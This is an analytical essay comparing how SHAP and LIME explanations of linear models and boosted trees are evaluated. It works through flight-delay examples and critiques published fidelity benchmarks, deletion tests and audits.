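Suppose a linear model forecasts a delay of 2 minutes, plus 0.4 minutes for each minute the incoming aircraft was late, plus 0.01 minutes for each kilometer of distance. The average flight has an incoming delay of 10 minutes and a distance of 1,000 km, so the average forecast is 16 minutes. For a flight with an incoming delay of 30 minutes and a distance of 1,500 km, the forecast is 29 minutes.

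| Reference | Incoming delay | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Coefficient × value | 12 | 15 |
| Coefficient × (value − mean) | 8 | 5 |

The incoming delay has the largest coefficient, but only because distance is measured in kilometers. In thousands of kilometers, the coefficient of distance would be 10. The products in the second row, plus the constant 2, add up to the forecast, and the product for distance is the largest. The centered contributions in the last row add up to 13, the gap between this forecast and the average one. Interventional SHAP returns exactly these contributions, so a perfect SHAP explanation would rank the features incorrectly by the standard of the second row. Three studies from 2023 each used a different row of this table and reached different verdicts.

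In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) used the second row. They trained linear regressions on 20 datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on 20 others. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each class. For the classifiers, they explained the log-odds, which both kinds compute as a sum of one term per feature. They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 5,000 samples and ranked the features by the size of their attributions. The table shows the average rank correlation with the reference.

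| Explained model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 |

Rahnama and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust either method for high-stakes classification. They suggest that classifiers have more complex decision boundaries than linear regressions. But a logistic regression is also linear on the log-odds scale, so the shape of the explained function can't account for a drop from 0.92 to 0.21.

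The reference probably accounts for part of it. Rahnama and colleagues standardized the numeric features to a mean of zero, which makes the second and third rows of the table identical for those features. But they turned each category into a column of zeros and ones, whose mean is not zero. Suppose a logistic regression adds 2 to the log-odds for flights of one airline, which operates 40% of all flights. For another airline's flight, the product of coefficient and value is 0, but the SHAP value is −0.8. With many airlines, all but one of the airline columns tie at zero in the reference, while SHAP gives each column its own value.

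The results by dataset fit this account fairly well. On the breast cancer data, where all 30 features are numeric, the correlations for logistic regression were 0.88 for LIME and 0.87 for SHAP. On census income data, where 8 of the 14 features are categorical, they were about −0.09 and −0.06. Spam detection is an exception, because all 58 features are numeric but SHAP scored only 0.22, against 0.86 for LIME. KernelSHAP's filtering of minor features might be responsible, if Rahnama and colleagues left it on. Carmichael and Scheirer switched it off in their test because it would have removed far too many features.

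Carmichael and Scheirer object to raw coefficients as a reference and compare contributions instead. They first add the mean of each true contribution back to the SHAP value, which is equivalent to using the third row. They explain generalized additive models, which sum one curve per feature and sometimes a few terms for pairs of features, and neural networks with the same additive structure. They measure cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

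| Data | Explained model | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive curves | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Additive neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Recidivism | Additive curves | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| Recidivism | Additive neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | Additive curves | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | Additive neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |

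SHAP's near-perfect scores are almost guaranteed mathematically, so they are less impressive than they look. Bordt and von Luxburg proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) that interventional SHAP recovers each feature's curve in any additive model without interactions. KernelSHAP needs only a modest sample of coalitions to do this, because the values of $v(S)$ in such a model lie exactly on the linear function it fits.

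LIME has no such guarantee. Carmichael and Scheirer turned off its bins, so it fitted a straight line to each curve. Suppose temperature adds z² minutes to a model's predicted delay, where z is the number of standard deviations from the mean, because frost and heat both slow an airport down. When z is 2, the contribution is 4 minutes. SHAP returns 3 because it subtracts the average contribution, which is 1, and adding that back gives 4. If temperatures are normally distributed and the model has 13 features, LIME's default kernel gives a slope of about 0.5 and a contribution of 1 minute. The kernel is so wide that the cold days, when delay falls as temperature rises, almost cancel the hot ones.

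In *Through the looking glass*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) used the reference in the first row, the size of the coefficients, for linear models. For decision trees, their reference was the set of features tested on the case's path, ranked by position and frequency. They trained 35 transparent models on 14 datasets and averaged five explanations per case. From each explanation they kept the features whose weights fell in the top 5% of the range, often a single feature. Precision is the share of those features that the model used according to the reference. The table gives averages over the seven regression datasets.

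| | LIME, decision trees | SHAP, decision trees | LIME, linear regression | SHAP, linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Rank correlation (Kendall) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

SHAP did better on trees and LIME on linear models, although Carmichael and Scheirer had found SHAP far ahead on linear models. Velmurugan and colleagues trace SHAP's weak results to its centering. If a student has an average value for the most heavily weighted feature, SHAP gives that feature almost no attribution. On their student scores data, SHAP's precision was 0.08 and LIME's was 1.00. LIME returns coefficients, so it does well when explanations are checked against a model's coefficients.

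The low recall on trees mostly reflects the 5% rule. On bike rental data, SHAP had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.06, which is what an explanation would score if it included only one of about 17 features tested on a path. The group's earlier paper, *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), avoided this by keeping as many features as there are tests on the tree's longest path.

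The path is also a questionable reference for the ranking because trees with identical outputs can have different paths, as the X1-first and X2-first trees do.

### Boosted trees with one split each

Known answers are also available for boosted trees, if each tree is a stump, meaning that it has a single split. Every stump tests one feature, so the ensemble is a sum of one step function per feature:

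$$F(x) = F_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(x_j)$$

The contribution of feature $j$, relative to the average forecast, is $f_j(x_j)$ minus its mean. For example, an ensemble might start at 6 minutes and have three stumps, with the learning rate already applied. The first adds 10 minutes if the incoming aircraft is over 15 minutes late, as it is for 40% of flights. The second adds 4 more if the aircraft is over 45 minutes late, as it is for 10%. The third adds 6 minutes for departures after 17:00, which are also 40% of flights.

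For a 15:00 departure whose aircraft is 30 minutes late, the forecast is 16 minutes. The incoming delay adds 10 minutes, compared with 4.4 on average, so its contribution is +5.6. The departure time adds nothing, compared with 2.4 on average, so its contribution is −2.4. Adding both contributions to the average forecast of 12.8 minutes gives 12.8 + 5.6 − 2.4 = 16.

Interventional SHAP gives the same numbers. With only the incoming delay known, the expected forecast is 6 + 10 + 2.4 = 18.4, which is 5.6 above the average. With only the departure time known, it is 6 + 4.4 = 10.4, and learning the incoming delay then raises it by 5.6 to 16. The incoming delay contributes the same amount in either order, so averaging over the orders changes nothing. Path-dependent SHAP also gives these numbers, because each stump splits on a single feature and so no counts depend on a split on another feature.

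LIME's coefficients depend on its bins. For an additive model, a feature's coefficient is the average step in the case's bin minus the average step in the other bins, regardless of the kernel width. Suppose the 30-minute delay falls in the top quarter of incoming delays and 15:00 falls in the third quarter of departure times, which runs past 17:00.

| Method | Base value or intercept | Incoming delay | Departure time | Sum |
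|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 12.8 | 5.6 | −2.4 | 16.0 |
| Interventional or path-dependent SHAP | 12.8 | 5.6 | −2.4 | 16.0 |
| LIME, quartile bins | 10.0 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 21.2 |
| LIME, bins cut at the stumps' thresholds | 14.0 | 8.0 | −6.0 | 16.0 |

With quartile bins, LIME gives the departure time the wrong sign, because 60% of the flights in its bin leave after 17:00. The sum is also 5.2 minutes too high. This ensemble has no interactions, so both errors come from the bins.

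With bins cut at the thresholds, LIME reproduces the forecast, and multiplying each of its coefficients by the share of flights outside the flight's bin gives the true contributions. These are the SHAP values, 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 and −6 × 0.4 = −2.4. The factor arises because LIME compares the flight with flights in other bins, while SHAP compares it with all flights. Both comparisons are valid, but LIME's coefficients should be multiplied by this factor before they are checked against centered contributions.

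A test like this needs only one additive feature, so not every tree has to be a stump. A feature is additive if the trees that use it use no other feature. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) gives a proof that the SHAP values of such a feature equal its partial dependence plus a constant, for both path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP. Partial dependence is the average forecast when every flight in a sample gets the same value of the feature. XGBoost's interaction constraints can make a feature additive. Researchers could do this for the incoming delay in the 500-tree flight-delay model, leave the other 41 features free to interact, and measure how closely LIME and KernelSHAP follow the incoming delay's partial dependence curve.

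TreeSHAP would pass the test, which in its case mainly checks the software. An exact contribution may also tell a reader very little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines whether an explanation of one prediction narrows down what the model could be doing. It shows that interventional SHAP is "fully uninformative" for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP value gives the height of a curve at one point, relative to its mean, and the curve could have any shape elsewhere. In the stump ensemble, the correct +5.6 for a 30-minute delay doesn't show that the forecast jumps by 4 minutes when the delay passes 45. The paper also proves that SHAP is informative for single trees of limited depth, which can output only a limited number of values.

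### Sharing out an interaction

Trees with two or more levels can combine features, and the ensemble is then no longer a sum of curves. A functional decomposition still expresses its output as the sum of a base value, a term for each feature alone, a term for each pair of features, and so on. Interventional SHAP splits each pair's term equally between the two features.

The size of that term depends on the background data, however, as the two-feature case with a prediction of 1.00 shows.

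| Background | Base value | X1 alone | X2 alone | Pair | SHAP value of X1 | SHAP value of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.740 | −0.390 | −0.340 | −0.010 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| All four sign combinations equally common | 1.765 | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.250 | −0.375 | −0.390 |

Both rows use the same tree and the same case, but the pair's term is 25 times larger in the second row, and the top feature changes. So a benchmark with interactions has known feature contributions only after someone has fixed the background data and decided how to divide the pair's term between the two features.

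Explainable boosting machines avoid the second decision. These are additive models fitted by boosting small trees on one feature at a time, usually with a limited number of terms for pairs of features. The model stores each feature's curve and each pair's table, so a person can read off every term of a forecast. In a benchmark of flight delays, this would be an advantage over additive CBR, whose shares come from a rule added afterwards. But if the model has pair terms, researchers would still need a convention for splitting each one between its two features to compare the model with SHAP, which reports one number per feature.

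When a model contains a term for features 1 and 2, Carmichael and Scheirer add up the explanation's shares for both features and compare the total with the model's. This is fair to all methods, but it can't detect a bad division within the pair. In the two-feature example, every method whose shares add up to −0.74 would get a perfect score, including path-dependent SHAP on both trees, even though it ranks the features in opposite orders on the two trees. Carmichael and Scheirer recognized this weakness and reported how closely the compared groups matched, on a scale where 1 means that every comparison concerned a single effect. The match was 0.98 for house prices and 0.66 for the home-equity loans. It was 0.50 for a network that classified handwritten digits, because all of that network's effects were pairs of pixels.

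Carmichael and Scheirer also generated 2,000 synthetic formulas, and every method's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and size of the interactions. SHAP's growing errors can't be due to the way it splits interactions. Exact SHAP values for a group of interacting features always add up to the group's true total minus its mean, for the same reason that all the SHAP values together add up to the prediction. The growing errors must come from approximations, such as KernelSHAP's sampled coalitions and the 100 representative points they used in place of the full background data. LIME explained only 39% of the formulas, against 91% for SHAP, partly because its altered rows included values for which a formula had no result. Its average errors therefore describe mostly the easier formulas.

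*Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) uses a reference that handles interactions differently. Its test models are sums of products of features. The reference for SHAP is the slope of the output with respect to a feature, times the feature's value. SHAP agreed almost perfectly with this reference only for terms with a single feature. For a product of features, the reference credits each feature with the whole product. Suppose the output is X1 × X2, both features are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the case has X1 = 1 and X2 = 2. The reference gives 2 to each feature, or 4 in total, although the output is 2. Interventional SHAP gives −0.875 to X1, which is below its average, and 0.625 to X2. These add up to −0.25, which is the output minus its mean of 2.25. The low agreement reflects the difference between the two definitions more than errors in SHAP.

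A more serious criticism, based on a theorem in *InstaSHAP* (2025), is that SHAP can't distinguish features that reinforce each other from features that duplicate each other. Suppose a flight has a late incoming aircraft and a short turnaround, and SHAP compares it with a background flight that has neither. In one model, either problem alone causes a 10-minute delay and both together cause 30 minutes. In another, either problem alone causes the full 30 minutes. SHAP attributes 15 minutes to each problem in both models. Fixing one problem would save 20 minutes under the first model and nothing under the second.

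Reporting interactions separately solves this, but the number of values grows quickly with tree depth. Bordt and von Luxburg also proved that Shapley-based interaction values up to order $n$ recover an additive model whose terms involve at most $n$ features. Values for single features and pairs are therefore enough for an ensemble of depth 2. With 42 features, that is 42 + 861 = 903 numbers for one flight. The flight-delay model has trees of depth up to 7, so its interactions can involve up to seven features. There are about 27 million sets of seven features, although the trees use only some of them.

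### Guarantees instead of averages

Logic-based checks identify sufficient features instead of dividing the prediction among all of them. Features are sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. In the two-feature example, a negative X2 guarantees an output of 2.03, so for a case with two negative values, X2 is sufficient and X1 is irrelevant. Interventional SHAP still gives X1 a share of the prediction in this case. The result of the logic-based check is the same for the X1-first and X2-first trees because it depends only on the outputs.

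A solver can check whether the features named in an explanation are enough to guarantee a boosted model's prediction. It takes the trees as logical constraints, fixes the named features at the case's values, and searches for values of the other features that change the prediction. If none exist, the explanation is proved sufficient. In 2019, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva applied such checks to explanations of XGBoost models, and most of those from heuristic methods failed.

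An explanation can easily fail this check, however, because the solver may pick any combination of feature values, and a single impossible flight is enough to reject the explanation. Interventional SHAP also uses impossible flights, but it averages over them. Neither LIME nor SHAP guarantees a sufficient set of features, so the check mostly refutes the assumption that a short list of top features is a complete reason for the prediction.

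A regressor needs a tolerance as well, since almost any change in the features moves a forecast by a few seconds. In the stump ensemble, fixing the incoming delay at 30 minutes keeps the forecast between 16 and 22 minutes, so the incoming delay alone determines it to within 6 minutes. Fixing the departure time at 15:00 lets the forecast range from 6 to 20 minutes. These ranges seem more useful to a traveller than a yes-or-no answer.

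Marques-Silva, Létoffé and Huang have used the same idea to argue that SHAP is misleading. In their tree with two yes-or-no features, feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but SHAP gives all the credit to feature 2. Defenders of SHAP can reply that the values correctly measure something else. Knowing feature 2 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, so feature 2 carries information on average even though it can't change this particular output.

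The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because Shapley's rule works with either question. Suppose the value function is 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the disputed tree, feature 1 then gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0, as the critics want. But these values divide up responsibility for a guarantee, so an airline could no longer read them as minutes of delay.

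## Tests that change the inputs and watch the ensemble

An explanation of a forecast implies that changing a feature with a large share should move the ensemble's output a lot, and that changing one with a small share should hardly move it. Anyone with the ensemble can check this without a benchmark model or a list of true contributions.

The three stumps from the previous section forecast 16 minutes for a 15:00 departure whose aircraft is 30 minutes late, and SHAP gives +5.6 to the incoming delay and −2.4 to the departure time. If the aircraft arrives on time, the forecast falls to 6. If the flight instead leaves at 18:00, the forecast rises to 22. These changes of 10 and 6 minutes match the order and signs of the SHAP values. But changing the incoming delay to 20 minutes or the departure time to 16:00 would have left the forecast at 16, and a researcher who had picked those values would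 have concluded that neither feature matters.

### Deletion curves

Many tests change the features one after another, in the order the explanation ranks them, and keep each change in place. Petsiuk and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2018. They blanked out a picture's pixels, most important first, and plotted how quickly the classifier lost confidence as a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from a blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first.

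Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted both curves to regressors. A classifier's confidence usually drops to about zero once the picture is blank, but a regressor still gives a forecast for a flight after every feature has changed. Hama and colleagues therefore change the case's feature values to those of a reference case and measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends.

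Suppose the reference flight has a punctual incoming aircraft and leaves at 18:00, so its forecast is 12 minutes. Replacing the incoming delay first takes the forecast from 16 to 6 and then to 12. Replacing the departure time first takes it from 16 to 22 and then to 12. A straight line from 16 to 12 is at 14 halfway along, so the first order falls 8 minutes below it and the second rises 8 minutes above it. A good explanation should identify both the order that lowers the forecast fastest and the order that raises it fastest.

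A random order would average 14, exactly on the line. Hama and colleagues show that random orders score zero on average for any additive model. If the model has interactions, a random order's insertion and deletion scores still add up to zero on average. The test therefore has a clear zero point, unlike the nDCG scores in the flight-delay studies.

KernelSHAP did best overall in a comparison with LIME and four gradient-based methods on house prices in Bangalore and particle collisions at CERN. The house-price model was a neural network, though, so this result provides little evidence about tree ensembles.

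### Choosing the replacement value

*BEExAI* (2024), a software benchmark for explanations, lists zero, the mean, the median and values sampled from other rows as the usual replacements for a feature's value. Its own tests use zero, which suits neural networks because it tends to bring their output close to zero. In a tree, zero sends the case left or right at a split like any other number.

The two-feature example shows how much depends on the choice. The case has a negative X1, a positive X2 and an output of 1.00.

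| Replacement value | Output after replacing X1 | Output after replacing X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the feature | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Value from a row with both features positive | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Value from a row with both features negative | 1.00 | 2.03 |
| Average over all training rows | 1.400 | 1.350 |

Replacing each feature with its median makes neither seem to matter, because the median of X1 is negative and the median of X2 is positive, as in the case itself. With a single reference row, either feature can rank first. Averaging over the training rows puts X1 slightly ahead, and interventional SHAP also ranks X1 first.

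The last agreement arises because interventional SHAP uses the same outputs, 1.400 and 1.350, as its value function. A test that samples its replacements from the training data therefore gives interventional SHAP an advantage. The benchmark by Pereira and colleagues includes a more extreme case, feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and uses the change in output as the attribution. It often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on a faithfulness measure that perturbs features in much the same way. On a deletion test, the average scores of LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation were within about 0.04 of one another in every group of similarly accurate models.

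Replacing features one by one also creates mixtures of two flights, some of which could not exist. Hama and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the reference carefully. For each house, they looked for others that differed in at least 12 features, kept the 20 most similar, and used the one whose predicted price differed most as the reference.

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 studies in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* and warned that fidelity results on tabular data often change with the settings of the test. A result may therefore reflect those settings more than how faithful the explanation is.

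### Rankings that beat SHAP

SHAP can score worse than another method on a deletion or insertion test even when its values are exactly right. Hama and colleagues give an example with three features, A, B and C. Changing A alone raises the forecast by 3 minutes, B alone by 2 and C alone by 1. A and B partly overlap, so changing both raises it by 3.5 minutes instead of 5.

The SHAP values are 2.25 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.00 for C. Changing the features in that order raises the forecast by a total of 3, then 3.5, then 4.5 minutes. If C comes before B, the totals are 3, 4 and 4.5, which is a better insertion curve. SHAP ranks B above C because it averages B's effect over orders with B before and after A. The curve includes only one order, in which changing A first already produces most of B's effect.

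*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) presents a method that searches for a set of features that makes a tree's output as high as possible when only those features are known, and as low as possible when only the others are known. In tests on decision trees for nine datasets, with 200 cases each, the method clearly beat Shapley values and several of their variants on insertion and was competitive on deletion.

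This is expected, since the method optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Li and colleagues' scores also need not add up to the prediction, so they could not serve as minutes of delay. Their theoretical result is more worrying for SHAP. If a method's attributions add up across models, as SHAP's do, they cannot reliably rank some pairs of feature sets. This follows from compressing the outputs for 2^M sets of known features into M numbers, and it doesn't show how often the problem matters in practice.

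### Multiplying flight features by two to six

In their 2025 study of synthetic flights, Islam and colleagues multiplied the values of the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked features by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, changing one feature at a time. They then recorded the percentage change in XGBoost's forecast.

| Ranking | Top five | Bottom five | Gap (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all clusters together | 27.0% | 16.0% | 11.0 | 0.001 |
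| LIME, all clusters together | 20.8% | 18.2% | 2.6 | 0.217 |
| SHAP, single clusters | 23.1–27.0% | 15.6–15.8% | 7.4–11.4 | 0.003 or less |
| LIME, single clusters | 26.0–27.0% | 15.7–15.9% | 10.1–11.3 | 0.001 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that SHAP separates influential features from minor ones better than LIME does. They attribute LIME's weak overall result to its focus on local explanations, which may not rank features well for a whole dataset. Within single clusters, LIME did about as well as SHAP, and in cluster six it did better, with a gap of 10.1 points against SHAP's 7.4.

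LIME's overall gap is oddly much smaller than its gap in any cluster. The reason may be that Islam and colleagues computed each feature's effect once, over all the flights, and used the clusters only to decide which features were in the top five. Any list with the same five features would then get the same score. This would explain why the top five features moved the forecast by exactly 27.0% for SHAP in five clusters, for LIME in two and for additive CBR in all six. Six groups of flights with different delays are unlikely to all react by the same percentage.

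If so, the test mostly repeats the study's comparison of top-five lists, in which SHAP matched additive CBR and LIME did not. The cluster results would not show how the ensemble responds to changes in that cluster's flights. The p-values are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they are consistent with a test on more than a hundred pairs of measurements that all come from ten features.

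Multiplication is a poor way to change a feature. A zero stays zero, so the test can't measure how much an aircraft being on time contributes to a forecast of a short delay. Multiplying by six turns an aircraft that was 10 minutes early into one that was an hour early, and a temperature of 10 degrees Celsius into 60 degrees. If the data are in kelvins, 283 becomes 1,698. Trees treat all values above a feature's highest threshold alike, so several of the five multiples may produce the same forecast.

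In the stump ensemble, multiplying the inputs even reverses the ranking of incoming delay and departure time. Doubling the incoming delay from 30 to 60 minutes raises the forecast from 16 to 20, or by 25%, and larger multiples add nothing. Doubling the departure time from 15:00 gives 30:00, which doesn't exist, but the ensemble treats it as later than 17:00 and raises the forecast to 22, or by 37.5%. The departure time looks more important than the incoming delay, although its true contribution is less than half as large.

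A better test would move each feature to values that occur in the data, such as its 10th and 90th percentiles. It would also report the change in minutes, because even a small change is a large percentage of a forecast close to zero.

### Small shifts in house and wine data

Spieker and colleagues (June 2026) added a fixed amount to each feature instead. They had standardized the features, so every shift was the same number of standard deviations. For 50 test rows per dataset, they compared the size of each feature's attribution with the size of the change in output. They tested the 16 boosted regressors of California house prices that they had collected to study the Rashomon effect. They also tested 27 models of wine quality, of which 11 were boosted and 16 were random forests or a close relative.

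| | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attribution and sensitivity | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Top feature failed to move the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Features with almost no attribution that still mattered | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Top two features' effects out of proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

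Random attributions had a rank correlation of about zero, so both methods give information about the models. They give much less on the wine data, where the 11 chemical features are correlated. The last row matters most to readers who treat attributions as amounts. Even when the ranking was right, the top feature's attribution could be twice the runner-up's without its effect being close to twice as large.

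LIME scored higher than SHAP on both datasets, but this doesn't make it more faithful. The test measures how the output responds when a feature shifts from its current value, which is close to a slope. SHAP measures how much the feature's current value moves the prediction away from the average.

The linear model from the previous section shows the difference. It adds 0.4 minutes for each minute of incoming delay and 0.01 minutes for each kilometer, and the averages are 10 minutes and 1,000 km. A flight with an incoming delay of 10 minutes and a distance of 1,500 km gets SHAP values of 0 and 5. If the standard deviations are 20 minutes and 500 km, a shift of one standard deviation changes the forecast by 8 minutes for incoming delay and 5 for distance. LIME without bins returns 8 and 5, matching these changes exactly, while SHAP ranks the two features in the wrong order. SHAP also fails the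 proportionality test here, although its values correctly measure how much each feature moves this flight's forecast from the average forecast.

LIME's default quartile bins would remove much of this advantage, because a feature in a middle bin gets a small coefficient too. Spieker and colleagues don't report whether they kept the bins. LIME may also lead because its explanations vary little from row to row. For nearly all of the models on the wine data, it ranked the same feature first in every row. If the models' sensitivities also change little between rows, a method that mostly describes average behavior will do well.

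Spieker and colleagues don't report the size of the shift either, and it matters more for trees than for smooth models. In the stump ensemble, moving the 15:00 departure by one hour doesn't change the prediction, while moving it by three hours adds 6 minutes. They acknowledge that their results depend on the size, which they chose after preliminary experiments.

### The audit with a constant score

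In August 2026, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, reported a strange result for XGBoost. Their data on food security in Madagascar had 253 records, 83 features and four classes of malnutrition. For 30 test records, they replaced the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features with their means and computed a fidelity score:

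$$F_k = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original output and $f(x_{\setminus k})$ is the output after replacing the top $k$ features. XGBoost's score was about 0.62 for every $k$ with both SHAP and LIME. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They think the model's probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the score can no longer be used to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

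The formula gives a score of 1 when removing the top features doesn't change the prediction at all, but Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a score near 1 as a sign that removing them noticeably shifts it. Subtracting a score from 1 gives the average change, so a score of 0.62 means an average change of 38%.

| Model | Explanation | Change after replacing 3 features | Change after replacing 82 features |
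|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| XGBoost | LIME | 37.8% | 38.0% |
| Random forest | SHAP | 14.2% | 24.3% |
| Random forest | LIME | 12.5% | 24.3% |
| Neural network | SHAP | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| Neural network | LIME | 1.6% | 26.6% |

Once 82 of the 83 features are set to their mean values, the ranking hardly matters, and SHAP and LIME reach almost the same change for each model. XGBoost reached that change after three replacements. The simplest reading is that its output depended almost entirely on two or three features and that both methods found them. A very good explanation of such a model should then produce a flat line at 38%. Ralinirina and colleagues instead single out the neural network with LIME as a case where the top three features are genuinely important, yet replacing those features changed the output by only 1.6%.

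XGBoost could easily have relied on so few features. The inputs include malnutrition phases and child stunting rates, and the target is a class of chronic malnutrition, so one or two inputs may nearly determine the class. By default, XGBoost considers every feature at every split, so it can use the same strong ones repeatedly. A random forest usually considers a random subset at each split, which spreads its reliance over more features. Overconfidence may still affect the size of the change, since an average of 38% could come from about 38% of the predictions flipping completely, but it doesn't explain why three features have as much effect as 82.

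For some records, TreeSHAP gave every feature a value of zero, so the top three were arbitrary, which complicates this reading. Ralinirina and colleagues take the zeros to mean that the model already had the answer. But SHAP values add up to the explained output minus its average, so they can't all be zero for a confident prediction that is far from average. TreeSHAP returns a separate list of values for each class, and the smallest class has only three records, so the zeros may belong to a class other than the predicted one.

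The audit didn't include a control with random rankings, which would help to settle the question. If replacing three randomly chosen features also changed XGBoost's output by 38%, the flat line wouldn't be evidence about SHAP or LIME. The audit also averaged the fidelity score with a measure of stability to get a "Trust Score", which therefore rewards explanations whose top features barely affect the model.

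### Tests by SHAP's own developers

Some of the older evidence in SHAP's favor comes from its developers. In a 2019 preprint, published in a journal in 2020, Lundberg and colleagues compared eight explanation methods, including TreeExplainer. They used 21 metrics and three types of classifier, with data on chronic kidney disease and two synthetic datasets. TreeExplainer performed best overall.

Eighteen of the metrics are deletion or insertion tests. They either keep or remove the features that raise the output most, lower it most or matter most to accuracy. They replace the hidden features with the mean, values from random training rows, or values imputed from the correlations between features. Using all three replacements is a strength because the choice can change the result considerably. Lundberg and colleagues note that imputation avoids unrealistic inputs but favors methods that give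 credit to correlated features.

The other three metrics are running time, local accuracy and whether theory guarantees consistency. TreeExplainer scores perfectly on the last two by design. The published chart rescales each metric so that the best method is at the top and the worst at the bottom, which hides the size of any lead. All the models were classifiers, so the benchmark did not test predictions of a number of minutes.

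SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, a notebook in the package's documentation, compares several SHAP algorithms with one another and with random attributions, but not with LIME. Despite its title, only the half on census incomes uses XGBoost, and the half on California house prices uses scikit-learn's boosting model. Random attributions did so much worse than the rest that the notebook repeats its charts without them to make the remaining differences visible. Those differences partly reflect different value functions. The notebook runs TreeExplainer without background data, which now gives path-dependent values, but its tests fill in hidden features from the training data, as interventional SHAP does.
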